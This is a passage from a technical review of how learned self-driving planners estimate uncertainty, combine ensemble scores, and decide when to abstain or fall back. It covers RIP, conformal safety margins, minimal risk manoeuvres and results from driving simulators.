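Changing the unit of length shifts every log-likelihood by the same amount, so it does not affect the variance. The variance does depend on how confident the models are. Suppose a trajectory exactly follows one model's prediction, and a second model predicts positions 1 centimetre away at each of 40 steps. If both models have a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, their scores differ by 20 and the variance is 100. With a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the scores differ by 0.2 and the variance is 0.01. When a car is waiting at a red light, the models can be so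 confident about its position that a tiny difference between them looks like serious disagreement.

### Averaging logs or averaging probabilities

Filos and colleagues present the mean of logs as Bayesian model averaging, but the ordinary Bayesian average is a different rule. It averages the densities themselves:

q̄(y | x) = (1/K) Σₖ qₖ(y | x)

Averaging the logs instead gives the logarithm of the geometric mean, which is the K-th root of the product of the densities, as the paper's table of rules shows. One density close to zero brings the product close to zero, so a single model can nearly rule out a trajectory. In an ordinary average of the densities, one very low value lowers the score only a little, and one high value is enough for a good score.

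In the example, the ordinary averages are 0.149 for y₄, 0.123 for y₁ and y₂, and 0.033 for y₃. The safe trajectory, y₃, ranks last, behind the two catastrophic ones, because a high score from just one model raises each of their averages. The geometric means are 0.036 for y₄, 0.030 for y₃, and 0.0025 for y₁ and y₂. If model 3 scored y₄ at −8 instead of −7, the ordinary average for y₄ would still be 0.149, but its geometric mean would drop to 0.026 and y₃ would rank first.

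When the models differ only slightly, the log of the ordinary average is about equal to the mean of the logs plus half their variance. For y₃, the log of the average is −3.42 and the mean of the logs is −3.5, and the gap of 0.08 is about half the variance of 0.17. The mean of logs therefore already penalises disagreement, compared with the ordinary Bayesian average. Choosing the trajectory with the highest mean is still Bayesian in one sense, since it maximises expected utility if a trajectory's utility is its log-likelihood. That may not be the right utility for a car, because log-likelihood measures how closely a trajectory resembles the expert's driving, not how much harm it would do.

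### Softer rules and the risk of one bad model

Under the worst-case rule, any one model can rule out a trajectory by giving it a low score, even if that model failed to train properly. Suppose a fourth, broken model scores the four trajectories at −10, −10, −12 and −11. Each score is lower than any from the first three models, so these become the worst-case scores. The rule then picks y₁ or y₂, the two catastrophic trajectories, based only on the broken model's scores. The variance of y₃ also rises from 0.17 to 13.7, so a threshold of 5 would reject the safe trajectory. If a broken model gave every trajectory the same very low score, the worst-case rule could not rank them.

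Filos and colleagues recognise this risk and suggest two softer rules, but report no tests of either. One is conditional value at risk, which averages the scores below a chosen quantile. Averaging the worst two of the four scores gives −9.5 for y₁ and y₂, −8 for y₃ and −9 for y₄, so y₃ is chosen again. This works because the broken model's score now makes up only half of each average. The rule needs an ensemble large enough for the worst fraction to include some sound models.

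The other rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, (1/K) Σₖ log qₖ(y | x) − λu(y). With the original three models, any λ above about 0.025 moves the choice from y₄ to y₃. However, an unusually good score raises the variance just as an unusually bad one does. With λ = 1, a trajectory that scores −3.5 under all three models gets a total of −3.5. If one model raised its score to −0.5 and the other two stayed the same, the mean would improve to −2.5, but the variance would rise to 2 and the total would fall to −4.5.

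### Penalising uncertainty during training

RIP deals with disagreement while the car is driving. *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic* (Henaff, Canziani and LeCun, 2019) instead trains a driving network beforehand to avoid situations in which a predictive model is uncertain.

Their method has two stages. The first trains a forward model, which takes the recent past and an action (acceleration and a change in direction) and predicts the next state of the traffic around the car. The second trains the driving network, or policy, entirely inside the forward model's predictions. The policy chooses an action, the forward model predicts what follows, and this repeats for T steps. Training adjusts the policy to minimise

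Σᵢ [C(ŝₜ₊ᵢ) + λU(ŝₜ₊ᵢ)], for i from 1 to T

Here ŝ is a predicted state. The policy cost C is high when the car is close to other vehicles or overlaps a lane marking. The uncertainty cost U is the variance of the prediction across several versions of the forward model, summed over all components of the predicted state. Henaff and colleagues made these versions using dropout. Every version receives the same random input for what other drivers might do, so U excludes this aleatoric uncertainty and measures only epistemic uncertainty. Henaff and colleagues also scaled U so that the penalty is zero unless the uncertainty is above its average on the training data.

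Without U, the policy can exploit the forward model's mistakes. In states far from the recordings, the predictions are more or less arbitrary, and some wrongly show an empty road. Training then steers the policy towards those states. Practice on a real road or in a simulator would expose the error, but here training uses only a fixed set of recordings.

Cameras on a 30-storey building overlooking Interstate 80 in the San Francisco Bay Area recorded 45 minutes of traffic, which yielded 5,596 vehicle trajectories. In the test, the policy controlled one car while the others replayed their recorded movements. A run succeeded if the car reached the end of the road segment without hitting another car or leaving the road.

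| Method | Success rate | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded human drivers | 100% | 209 m |
| Constant speed and direction | 16.2% | 87 m |
| Imitation of one action at a time | 7.3% | 74 m |
| Forward model, no uncertainty penalty | 0% | 12–17 m |
| Forward model with uncertainty penalty | 69–75% | 162–171 m |

The ranges cover different versions of the forward model. For one version, the two methods differ only in the penalty, so comparing them isolates its effect. A further measurement shows directly that the policy trained without the penalty exploited the forward model. Its predicted cost was 0.05, but its uncertainty was 1,081. The policy trained with the penalty had a higher predicted cost, 0.13, but its uncertainty was 0.4 and it drove far better.

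Henaff and colleagues also trained a policy without an uncertainty estimate. They trained it to stay close to the recorded trajectories over many predicted steps, and it succeeded in 63.7% of runs. This suggests that much of the gain comes from keeping the car near the data, whether or not the training uses an uncertainty estimate.

A failure rate of at least 25% is far too high for a road. Part of it may come from the replayed cars, which did not brake or swerve to avoid the controlled car. More importantly, the test used the same stretch of highway as the training data, so the results show that the penalty stops a policy from driving itself into unfamiliar states, but not that it helps when the car meets an unfamiliar scene, such as a roundabout. The finished policy is also a single network that gives no warning when a scene is unfamiliar. To produce a warning, the car would have to keep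 running the forward model and computing U.

### Planners that estimate uncertainty in the road and map

Several planners from 2025 and 2026 estimate uncertainty in what the car perceives, not in what the expert would do.

UncAD (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) builds a map of lane markings and road edges from camera images. For each point on the map, the network outputs a position μ and a spread b in each direction, which define a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak. The planner gives a score of zero to any trajectory that passes through places where the road edge could well be. On recorded scenes from the nuScenes dataset, adding UncAD to a planner called VAD reduced the collision rate from 0.23% to 0.17% and the rate of leaving the drivable area from 1.39% to 0.80%.

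Only part of this gain comes from the uncertainty estimate. With the estimate alone, departures fell to 1.01% but collisions rose slightly, to 0.25%. Collisions fell when Yang and colleagues also had the planner generate several trajectories for each command, which could have helped even without the estimate.

SUPER-AD, from Ryu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SUPER-AD*, divides the area around the car into a grid seen from above and estimates the probability p that each cell is drivable. The network also predicts how noisy its own outputs are, and p is an average over that noise. Each cell gets the score

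S = p(1 − H) + 0.5H

where H is the entropy of p, which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches 1 when p is 0.5. A cell with p = 0.99 scores 0.95, and one with p = 0.9 scores only 0.71. A trajectory's score is that of its least safe cell, which is the worst-case idea again, applied to places instead of models.

On difficult scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark, SUPER-AD scored 69.7 out of 100, compared with 66.2 for DiffusionDrive, a planner that also uses laser readings. The drivable-area map raised the score more than the uncertainty did. The map alone raised it from 59.7 to 66.6, and including uncertainty raised it to 69.2. When Ryu and colleagues instead attached uncertainty to the points of a line-based map, as UncAD does, the score fell from 59.7 to 59.0.

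*UniUncer* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the Laplace estimate to other road users by predicting a spread for the corners and centre of each vehicle. It also learns to rely more or less on past information depending on the current uncertainty. On nuScenes, the average distance from the recorded trajectory fell from 0.61 to 0.57 metres. On a hard two-stage version of NAVSIM, the overall score rose from 25.9 to 28.7. The entire gain came from the second stage, which uses computer-rendered scenes, while the first-stage score fell from 65.5 to 64.1. The spread estimates added 0.8 points to the overall score, and the control over past information added the other 2.0.

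These estimates are mostly aleatoric, and the way the networks learn them shows why they don't reveal missing training data. UncAD's training loss for each coordinate is

log(2b) + |p − μ| / b

where p is the true position. For a group of similar-looking points, this loss is lowest when b equals the average size of the error. The network therefore learns to output a large b for the kinds of points it often misplaced in training, such as distant or hidden road edges. But b is a network output like any other. At the first roundabout, the network may misplace the edge of the central island by metres and still output a b of 10 centimetres, because no training example penalised it for doing so.

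The estimate can still rise in an unfamiliar scene that looks like a difficult familiar one. Gao and colleagues show that UniUncer gave a higher spread for some rendered vehicles with visual defects, but they leave epistemic uncertainty and robustness outside the training data to future research. Ryu and colleagues also leave uncertainty in the model itself to future work.

Drawing many trajectories from one generative planner has a similar limitation. The spread of the samples reflects how many options that model gives a reasonable probability, so if it has wrongly learned that only one option exists, all the samples will be similar. In *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Wintel, Høeg and colleagues (2025) drew 128 trajectories from a single diffusion model and made the car brake when their speeds varied too much. This improved the driving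 score on one simulator benchmark by 1.7%. On a second benchmark, collisions fell from 1.1 to 1.02 per kilometre, but the score did not improve because the car ran out of time more often.

### Do models disagree where data is missing?

RIP relies on separately trained models giving different answers outside their training data, but nothing in their training guarantees that they will. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, notes that ensemble disagreement involves no direct comparison with the training inputs. If the models' errors are strongly correlated, the ensemble's uncertainty estimate is low even when its answer is wrong.

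Driving models are likely to make correlated errors, because all K models learn from the same expert and every resample of the recordings has the same gaps. At the roundabout, every model may favour the left turn it learned at ordinary junctions. That turn could then score −1, −1.2 and −0.9, with a variance of 0.02. Every aggregation rule, including the worst case, would rate it highly, and a threshold on the variance would not reject it. The same applies to any shortcut that works throughout the training data, like ALVINN's reliance on a ditch.

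Models can also agree because their inputs don't show the problem. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026), which uses an ensemble to predict a simulated car's next observation, warns that a hidden vehicle may cause no disagreement if the visible traffic is easy to predict.

Disagreement between networks can be a worse sign of unfamiliar input than a single network's indecision. In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) trained five networks to recognise 200 kinds of object and showed them images from nine other collections. Disagreement between the five detected the unfamiliar images with an average AUROC of 83.5%. The entropy of a single network's output, which measures how undecided that network is, reached 86.0%, and averaging the entropy over the five networks reached 88.1%. Disagreement did worse because networks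 can disagree strongly only if each is confident, and on most of the unfamiliar images each network was undecided.

The exception was a collection of images chosen because they fooled a trained network into a confident answer. Disagreement was the best measure on these images. This case may be more relevant to driving, where the main danger is a confidently wrong planner. The result may also not carry over because RIP's models output densities over trajectories instead of choosing among 200 labels. In simulator tests covered later, the variance in RIP did help predict crashes.

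Disagreement can rise too little outside the training data. *Deeply Uncertain* (2020) compared methods on a simple physics problem and found that, far from the training range, the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty was much smaller than its errors.

Larger networks may make this worse. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, points out that if each member of an ensemble is the average of many networks, the members become more alike as more networks are averaged, and their disagreement shrinks towards zero. In a small example with four training points, this happened even far from the data. Kirsch suggests that a wide network may act like such an average internally. In experiments on handwritten digits, wider networks disagreed less on both familiar and unfamiliar images.

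Wider networks were slightly better at ranking unfamiliar images above familiar digits, even though the gap between the two had narrowed. A planner's variance threshold set for one network could therefore be far too high for a larger one. Kirsch notes that the experiments are consistent with the proposed explanation but don't prove it.

One obvious remedy is to make the members more different. They usually share the same architecture and training data and differ only in their random seeds, according to *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025). RIP's resampling adds some variety. However, in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe (2023) studied nearly 600 ensembles of image classifiers and found that encouraging large networks to differ often made the ensemble's predictions worse.

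The computation that ensembles require gives designers a reason to use less varied models. *Mimir* (2025), which presents a diffusion planner, describes the resources needed to train and deploy several models as the drawback of ensembles. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reduces the computation by giving the members a shared encoder, the part of the network that summarises the scene, and keeping only the final layers separate. If that encoder leaves out the direction of traffic round the island, none of the members can use it, so the omission won't make them disagree about the left turn.

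## Deciding when to abstain and what the car does then

Every fallback has its own risks, so a car should abstain from its learned plan only if the fallback is likely to turn out better. High variance between models is not enough to decide this, because it doesn't measure how bad the plan could be or how dangerous it would be to stop.

### Comparing the plan with the alternatives

In 1970, the computer scientist C. K. Chow published a rule for when an automatic classifier, such as a machine that reads printed characters, should refuse to answer. It should reject a case when the expected loss of its best answer exceeds the cost of rejecting:

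minₐ E[loss(a) | x] > c

Here x is the input, a is a possible answer (for a planner, a trajectory) and c is the loss from rejecting. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer has a loss of 0, the expected loss is the probability of error. A classifier with c = 0.1 should then answer only if its answer is at least 90% likely to be right.

If the car hands the decision to a helper, the cost also depends on how well the helper does. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, give the optimal rule for choosing among several decision-makers, which is to pick the one with the lowest expected loss plus consultation fee. With one planner and one helper, the car should hand over when

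L(planner) > L(helper) + cost of asking

Suppose the planner has a 2% chance of crashing and a crash counts as a loss of 1,000 in some common unit, so its expected loss is 20. A remote helper would have a 0.5% chance of crashing, for an expected loss of 5, and asking for help adds another 5 for delay and staff time. The total is 10, so the car should ask. If a queue of other cars raises the loss from asking to 20, the total becomes 25, and the car should follow its own plan unless another fallback has an expected loss below 20. For example, if pulling over has an expected loss of 12, including the risk that someone hits the parked car, it should pull over.

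These rules need good estimates of risk. Asking is worthwhile if the planner estimates a crash risk above 1% without the queue, or above 2.5% with it. In an unfamiliar scene, the estimate could be wrong by far more than either threshold. A planner at its first roundabout might estimate a 0.1% crash risk for the left turn into oncoming traffic. The expected loss would then be 1, so the car would neither ask nor stop.

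The helper's risk is also hard to estimate. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves that a system that chooses between human and machine needs estimates fine-grained enough to identify the cases in which each does better. The system cannot get such estimates when the human relies on information it cannot observe. For example, a remote helper might know from the police that the road ahead is closed, and the car's data would not show how useful it was to ask.

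### Setting a threshold

Engineers can't put RIP's variance directly into these formulas because it isn't a probability of crashing. They can instead choose a threshold using validation data, meaning scenes held out of training for which they know whether the plan would have been dangerous.

Suppose engineers have 200 dangerous scenes and accept a miss rate of 10%. They sort the 200 scores and put the threshold between the 20th and 21st lowest, so the alarm misses 20 scenes. The false alarm rate is the share of safe scenes that score above the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more dangers but causes more false alarms, so how far to lower it depends on how harmful missed dangers and false alarms are.

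Even when the false alarm rate is low, most alarms can be false, because real danger is rare. Suppose the car checks its plan once a second, the false alarm rate is 1%, and one real danger arises per 100 hours, which the alarm catches 90% of the time. In 100 hours, the car makes 360,000 checks and gets about 3,600 false alarms and 0.9 real ones, so about one alarm in 4,000 is real. If it stopped at every alarm, it would stop about 36 times an hour. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about one in 400,000.

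Repeated alarms are stronger evidence of danger than a single alarm if their errors are independent. An alarm is 90 times as likely in a dangerous second as in a safe one (90% against 1%), so each alarm in a row multiplies the odds of danger by 90. The odds start at 1 to 360,000. They rise to 1 to 4,000 after one alarm, about 1 to 44 after two, and about 2 to 1 after three.

In practice, successive errors are rarely independent, because whatever confused the detector is usually still in view a second later. If half of all false alarms are followed by another, 0.25% of checks complete a run of three false alarms. That is 900 in 100 hours, and only about one in 1,200 triple alarms is real. Waiting for the third alarm also adds a two-second delay, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres.

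### Conformal prediction

A threshold that misses 10% of 200 validation scenes will not miss exactly 10% of new ones. Conformal prediction is a method for choosing thresholds and safety margins that accounts for this difference, and it works with any model, even a poor one.

Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, apply it to the clearance between a car and other road users over the next four seconds. Their procedure has four steps:

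1. Fix the whole planner, including how it chooses among candidate trajectories.
2. Run it on n calibration drives. For each drive, subtract the actual clearance from the predicted clearance to get a score. A high score means that the planner was too optimistic.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − η) rounded up and η is the accepted failure rate. Call this score q.
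4. On a new drive, subtract q from the predicted clearance. The result is the certified clearance.

Chang and Ahmed used 150 calibration drives and accepted a failure rate of 10%. Since 151 × 0.9 = 135.9, q was the 136th smallest score. If the new drive is of the same kind as the calibration drives, its score is equally likely to take any of the 151 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the lowest 136 is 136/151, or just over 90%, and whenever it is, the actual clearance is at least the certified one.

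They tested this on recorded drives from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. When the planner used a single prediction of how other road users would move, q was 1.43 metres, so a predicted clearance of 2 metres certified only 0.57 metres. The certified clearance was zero or more for 68.7% of plans. When the planner instead used the average clearance over the worst tenth of its sampled predictions, q fell to 0.03 metres and the certified clearance was zero or more for 87.3% of plans. The actual clearance was at least the certified one in 93.3% to 96.7% of 150 test drives. Even with the second method, a car that abstained whenever the certified clearance was negative would have rejected about one plan in eight.

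The guarantee is an average over all drives, so the permitted failures could all happen at one kind of junction. It limits the chance that a plan is both certified and unsafe, which can be much lower than the chance that a certified plan is unsafe. If a planner certified only one plan in ten, every certified plan could be unsafe without breaking the guarantee. In these tests, 0.7% to 2% of drives had a certified plan that turned out unsafe.

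A failure rate of 10% is also far too high for collisions, and a lower rate needs much more data. Accepting one failure in 1,000 takes at least 999 calibration drives. With fewer, k is larger than n, so q becomes infinite and the car rejects every plan.

Choosing among candidate trajectories can invalidate a safety guarantee. A planner that picks the safest-looking of 15 trajectories tends to pick one whose clearance it has overestimated. *JEPA-Shield* (2026), which puts a conformal safety margin around planned motion, warns that its guarantee does not hold for all candidates at once. Chang and Ahmed avoid the problem by calibrating only on the trajectory that the planner selects.

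Conformal prediction doesn't improve the underlying forecast, as *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) points out, and a poor forecast leads to a large margin. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) gives an example in which the forecast assumed a vehicle would keep its speed and heading, but the vehicle turned. The calibrated region contained the vehicle's true path, but the region's radius grew from about 1 metre after half a second to about 27 metres after six seconds, enough to cover an entire junction. A car that had to stay out of such regions could hardly move in traffic.

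Engineers can use the same ranking argument to set an alarm's threshold. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) simulated an aircraft taxiing down a runway, with a neural network estimating its position from camera images. The network was trained on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, but the tests included rain, snow and darkness. Their alarm score was the error of a second network trained to compress and reconstruct the clear-morning images, since such networks usually reconstruct unfamiliar images badly.

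They recorded 100 calibration runs and noted the score at the first serious position error in each run that had one. With m such failures and a threshold set to miss a fraction δ of them, the miss rate on new runs is at most δ + 1/(m + 1). In 900 test runs, the miss rate stayed within this bound, and false alarms were close to zero even with permitted miss rates as low as 5%. With a permitted rate of 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and over 80% of those the alarm stopped would otherwise have left it. This is a good result from few examples, but a lower miss rate again requires more. A limit of 5% takes at least 20 recorded failures and a limit of 0.1% takes at least 1,000, which would be hard to collect on real roads.

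### Guarantees under distribution shift

The ranking argument depends on exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case were equally likely to occur in any order. A first roundabout after 150 drives through right-angled crossings breaks this assumption. The 90% guarantee would not apply there, and the planner's error could be larger than all 150 calibration errors.

A smaller change, such as moving to another city, may also cause problems. When Chang and Ahmed calibrated each city separately, using a single prediction for other road users, q was 0.15 metres in Pittsburgh and 2.70 metres in Singapore. A margin calibrated in Pittsburgh could therefore be far too small for Singapore. However, each city had only 50 calibration drives, and a few large errors account for the Singapore figure.

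The bound that Sinha and colleagues derived shows what happens to the guarantee. Under distribution shift, it gains a third term:

miss rate ≤ δ + 1/(m + 1) + TV

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between an event's probability under the old conditions and its probability under the new ones. The guarantee weakens slightly if the conditions differ slightly, and the bound becomes useless if they share no possible outcomes, because TV is then 1.

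One remedy is to widen the margin in advance. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) adds a correction that preserves the guarantee for any shift up to a chosen size r. A large r makes the car very cautious, so the researchers keep r small by measuring current conditions, such as traffic density, and generating synthetic calibration data for them with a diffusion model. In a simulated two-lane corridor with two oncoming or neighbouring road users, this kept coverage at the 90% target in ten shifted environments, with almost no collisions. A margin calibrated once, without the correction, often led to collisions when the car followed its first plan to the end. Replanning at every step prevented many of these collisions, even though the predictions still missed their coverage target.

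The guarantee requires an upper limit on the shift, and Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can determine this limit without some prior knowledge. They trained the diffusion model on five of the ten environments, and the other five lay between or next to these. Adapting to such similar environments is much easier than going from crossings to roundabouts.

Another approach adjusts the margin while driving. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, update the failure rate used to compute the margin after every observation:

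δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here δ is the target failure rate, γ is the learning rate, and eₜ is 1 if the other road user left the predicted region and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and a learning rate of 0.05, each miss lowers δₜ by 0.045, which widens the margin. Each success raises δₜ by 0.005, which narrows the margin, so it takes nine successes to offset one miss.

This guarantee holds even if the future doesn't resemble the past, but it applies only to the average over time. If δₜ starts at 10% in this example, the average chance of staying safe over T steps is at least 90% minus 3/T, which is 80% after 30 steps and 89% after 300. The misses could still all occur during the few seconds the car spends at a roundabout, and the margin grows only after the first miss. *CoCoNav* (2026), which adapts a related method to robots moving through crowds, also guarantees only a long-run average.

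The guarantee also requires the planner to always find a trajectory that respects the margin. In simulations by Dixit and colleagues of a drone dodging a frisbee, the planner found one in only 81% to 84% of runs. The drone avoided the frisbee in at least 99% of those runs and flew closer to it than with older methods, which kept unnecessarily wide margins. But the older methods found a valid plan more often, in 87% to 98% of runs. A sudden increase in the margin can leave the planner with no acceptable trajectory, so it still needs a fallback.

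### A moving car has no neutral action

A classifier that declines to answer can wait indefinitely for a person to look at the case, but a moving car that waits is still following a plan, which is to keep its current speed and steering angle. At 100 km/h, it covers 28 metres every second. Braking gently to a stop (at 3 metres per second squared) takes about 9 seconds and 129 metres from that speed, or 5 seconds and 32 metres from 50 km/h.

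The table compares the main fallbacks. The braking times assume gentle braking, and the other times are rough.

| Fallback | Speed of the car | Time needed | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Lower, still moving | About 1 second per 10 km/h | The path itself may be wrong |
| Stop in lane | Falls to zero | 5 seconds from 50 km/h, 9 from 100 | A vehicle behind hits the car, or it blocks others |
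| Pull over | Falls to zero after a lane change or turn | Until there is a free space | Changing lanes with faulty perception |
| Rule-based backup planner | Can stay normal | One planning cycle, often 0.1 seconds | Its rules may not fit the scene, or its inputs may be wrong |
| Ask the person in the car to take over | Usually stays normal | Several seconds | The person is not ready |
| Remote assistance | Usually slow or stationary | Seconds to minutes | A lost connection or overloaded staff |

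A backup planner is the fastest option and can keep the car moving, but it often receives the same list of lanes and objects as the learned planner. In that case, it can correct a bad decision about a pedestrian but not a failure to detect one. A remote human assistant may understand the scene far better than the software but needs time to look at it, so remote assistance works best when the car has already stopped somewhere safe.

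A successful fallback ends in a minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses this term for a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The manoeuvre that leads there is called a minimal risk manoeuvre. Neither is necessarily safe. For example, a car that stops on a railway crossing is in great danger. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) criticises the concept for assuming that less motion means less risk, and *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre carried out without analysing the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre.

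According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), the hard shoulder is usually the least risky place for the car to stop, especially on a highway, while stopping in the lane is less dangerous on urban and rural roads than on highways. If a car has stopped in its lane, whoever takes charge should check whether it can still drive to the shoulder or return to traffic.

Timing matters just as much. If the car is travelling at 50 km/h and detects from 40 metres away that the roundabout is unfamiliar, it can brake gently and wait at the entrance. If it detects this only after entering, stopping blocks the circulating traffic.

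### Keeping a fallback within reach

A planner can prepare for this by always keeping a safe way out. In Sinha and colleagues' method, engineers first define a recovery set of states where the vehicle can remain safe without the failed component. For a car, one such state could be standing still on the hard shoulder.

At every step, the planner computes a normal plan and a fallback plan that start with the same action. The fallback must reach the recovery set within a fixed number of steps and use only sensors that still work after the failure. It must also succeed for every disturbance, such as wind, and every position error within stated limits. The vehicle carries out the shared first action. If there is no alarm at the next step, the planner computes two new plans. If there is an alarm, the vehicle follows the rest of the old fallback, which the planner computed while its position estimate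 was still reliable.

Sinha and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated drone that had to cross a busy road and could land safely on either side. The drone slowed down near the road and kept the near side within reach until the planner found a fallback that could get it to the far side. A drone that searched for a fallback only after its vision failed came down on the road.

Similarly, the planner would let a car onto a long bridge without a shoulder only if the planner had a fallback that ended in a safe place. If the bridge were too long for any fallback to cross, the car would wait in front of it forever, unless the engineers accepted stopping in the lane as a recovery state.

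The safety proof assumes that the alarm detects the failure in time, and the drone simulation used a perfect alarm. The method has no way to return to normal driving after an alarm. It also addresses perception failures rather than planning errors. If a learned planner handles roundabouts incorrectly, the fallback would need to identify safe places using a source without the same error, such as a map showing the direction of traffic.

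Sometimes the car needs only a little more time. *Efficient Hybrid Hard-Soft Signal Temporal Logic MPC for Driving under Multimodal Uncertainty* (Manas and Paschke, 2026) lets a planner postpone its decision by 0.1 seconds at a time. The planner can do this when a road user within 9 metres has two likely courses whose probabilities differ by less than 25 percentage points, when a crossing road user is very close, or when at least three road users are nearby.

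Before the car postpones, a safety check called a shield simulates a fixed set of controls (accelerations and steering angles). It runs each for up to 1.5 seconds against every predicted movement of the other road users and picks the one with the largest worst-case clearance. If even that control brings the car too close to someone, the car must compute a full plan instead of postponing. If the full planner fails, it tries again without its preferences for comfort and extra distance but with the same minimum distance and speed limit. If that fails too, the car uses an emergency control from the shield's set.

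In 300 simulated drives, the planner postponed 10.5% of its steps overall and 16.5% to 22.0% in the three intersection scenarios. It succeeded in 298 drives with no collisions or recorded rule violations. Manas and Paschke did not test the same planner without postponement, so it is unclear how much postponement contributed to these results. They also offer no formal guarantee for the postponed steps.

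Postponing a decision helps with aleatoric uncertainty, because another driver's intention often becomes clear within a second. Waiting at an unfamiliar roundabout, however, doesn't add to the planner's training data. The shield also relies on the predicted movements of other road users, so if the prediction model wrongly predicts that circulating traffic will leave the roundabout, the shield could approve a path straight into that traffic.

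## Experiments in driving simulators

In a simulator, researchers can put a learned planner into scenes that its training data lacks and let it crash. Filos and colleagues built the CARNOVEL benchmark for this purpose in the CARLA simulator and used it to test RIP.

### Unfamiliar turns, hills and roundabouts

Filos and colleagues trained every planner on recordings of CARLA's rule-based autopilot driving in only one of the simulator's virtual towns, Town01. The test routes had road shapes that Town01 lacks. Seven had turns at unusual angles, four had hills and five had roundabouts. Each planner drove every route ten times, from a different random starting state each time. A run succeeded only if the car reached its destination without a crash or a traffic violation.

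| Planner | Turns (70 runs) | Hills (40 runs) | Roundabouts (50 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 74% ± 11 | 70% ± 11 | 20% ± 9 |
| Ensemble, best case | 69% ± 9 | 75% ± 0 | 6% ± 10 |
| RIP, mean of logs | 84% ± 14 | 97.5% ± 8 | 38% ± 6 |
| RIP, worst case | 87% ± 14 | 87.5% ± 13 | 42% ± 6 |

Both RIP rules beat the single model on all three kinds of road. The best-case rule also uses an ensemble, but it succeeded in only 81 of the 160 runs, compared with 90 for the single model, so the gain comes from how RIP combines the models' scores, not just from having several models. Each RIP rule succeeded in 117 runs, so these results are no reason to prefer one over the other.

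Filos and colleagues call the margins standard errors, but they match the standard deviation across ten rounds in which the planner drives each route once. For example, the worst-case rule's unrounded result at roundabouts is 42% ± 6.32, exactly what the car would score by completing two of the five roundabout routes in nine rounds and three in one round. If this reading is right, the true standard errors are about a third as large, and luck within the rounds explains little of RIP's advantage.

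It also suggests that repeated runs on the same route mostly ended the same way, so the 50 roundabout runs may provide little more evidence than five would. In an average round, the better RIP rule completed about one more route of each kind than the single model: 6.1 turns instead of 5.2, 3.9 hills instead of 2.8, and 2.1 roundabouts instead of 1.0. These results are encouraging, but they come from 16 routes.

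RIP did not always reduce infractions. On the unusual turns, the mean rule completed more runs than the single model but had more infractions per kilometre, 7.9 compared with 5.6. The worst-case rule had 4.9. With margins of about 4 to 6, these differences could be due to chance. The rate fell much more clearly on hills, from 6.9 infractions per kilometre to 0.3 with the mean rule and 1.8 with the worst-case rule. At roundabouts, it fell only from 6.2 to 5.5 with the mean rule and 4.3 with the worst-case rule, and even the better rule failed in more than half of the runs.

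Better perception would not have solved the problem. Filos and colleagues also tested a planner from an earlier method, Learning by Cheating, that received the exact state of the simulation instead of camera images. It completed 2 of the 70 turn runs and none of the roundabout runs. The camera-based version of the same method, trained in Town01 and tested in Town02, had solved almost all of CARLA's standard challenge. That challenge varied the weather, traffic and starting points, but included no unfamiliar road shapes such as roundabouts.

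### Warnings four seconds before a crash

Filos and colleagues also tested whether a planner's uncertainty could warn of a crash. They collected 50 crashes for each method and checked the planner's uncertainty four seconds before each impact. RIP's variance was a useful warning signal, unlike the single model's negative log-likelihood, which is high when the model assigns low probability to an expert driving as planned.

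Four seconds is enough for a car travelling at 50 km/h to brake gently and stop short of a stationary obstacle. The car covers 56 metres in that time at constant speed and needs 32 metres to stop, so it could wait another 1.7 seconds before braking.

This is some of the most direct evidence that disagreement between models provides information that one model's likelihood does not. However, each method had its own set of crashes, so the two signals were not tested on the same scenes. It is also unclear whether the variance was high because a crash was coming or because the road had an unfamiliar shape. The test was too small to establish a false alarm rate as low as continuous driving requires, which was about one in 400,000 checks in the earlier example.

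### Ensembles with built-in disagreement

Separately trained networks may agree even where they have no data. To make this less likely, two papers from 2020 add a different fixed, random component to each network. Their planners learn from rewards in a simulator (reinforcement learning) instead of imitating an expert.

The planner estimates an action value Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s and drives as well as possible afterwards. Rewards further in the future count slightly less. Ten pairs of networks each produce an estimate:

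Qₖ(s, a) = fₖ(s, a) + βpₖ(s, a)

Training adjusts fₖ, while pₖ keeps its random initial weights and β scales pₖ. In situations like those in the training data, each fₖ learns to compensate for its own pₖ, so the ten totals agree. In a new situation, fₖ has not been trained to compensate, so the random differences between the pₖ should remain in the totals. The totals can still agree in a new situation if the input leaves out whatever makes it new.

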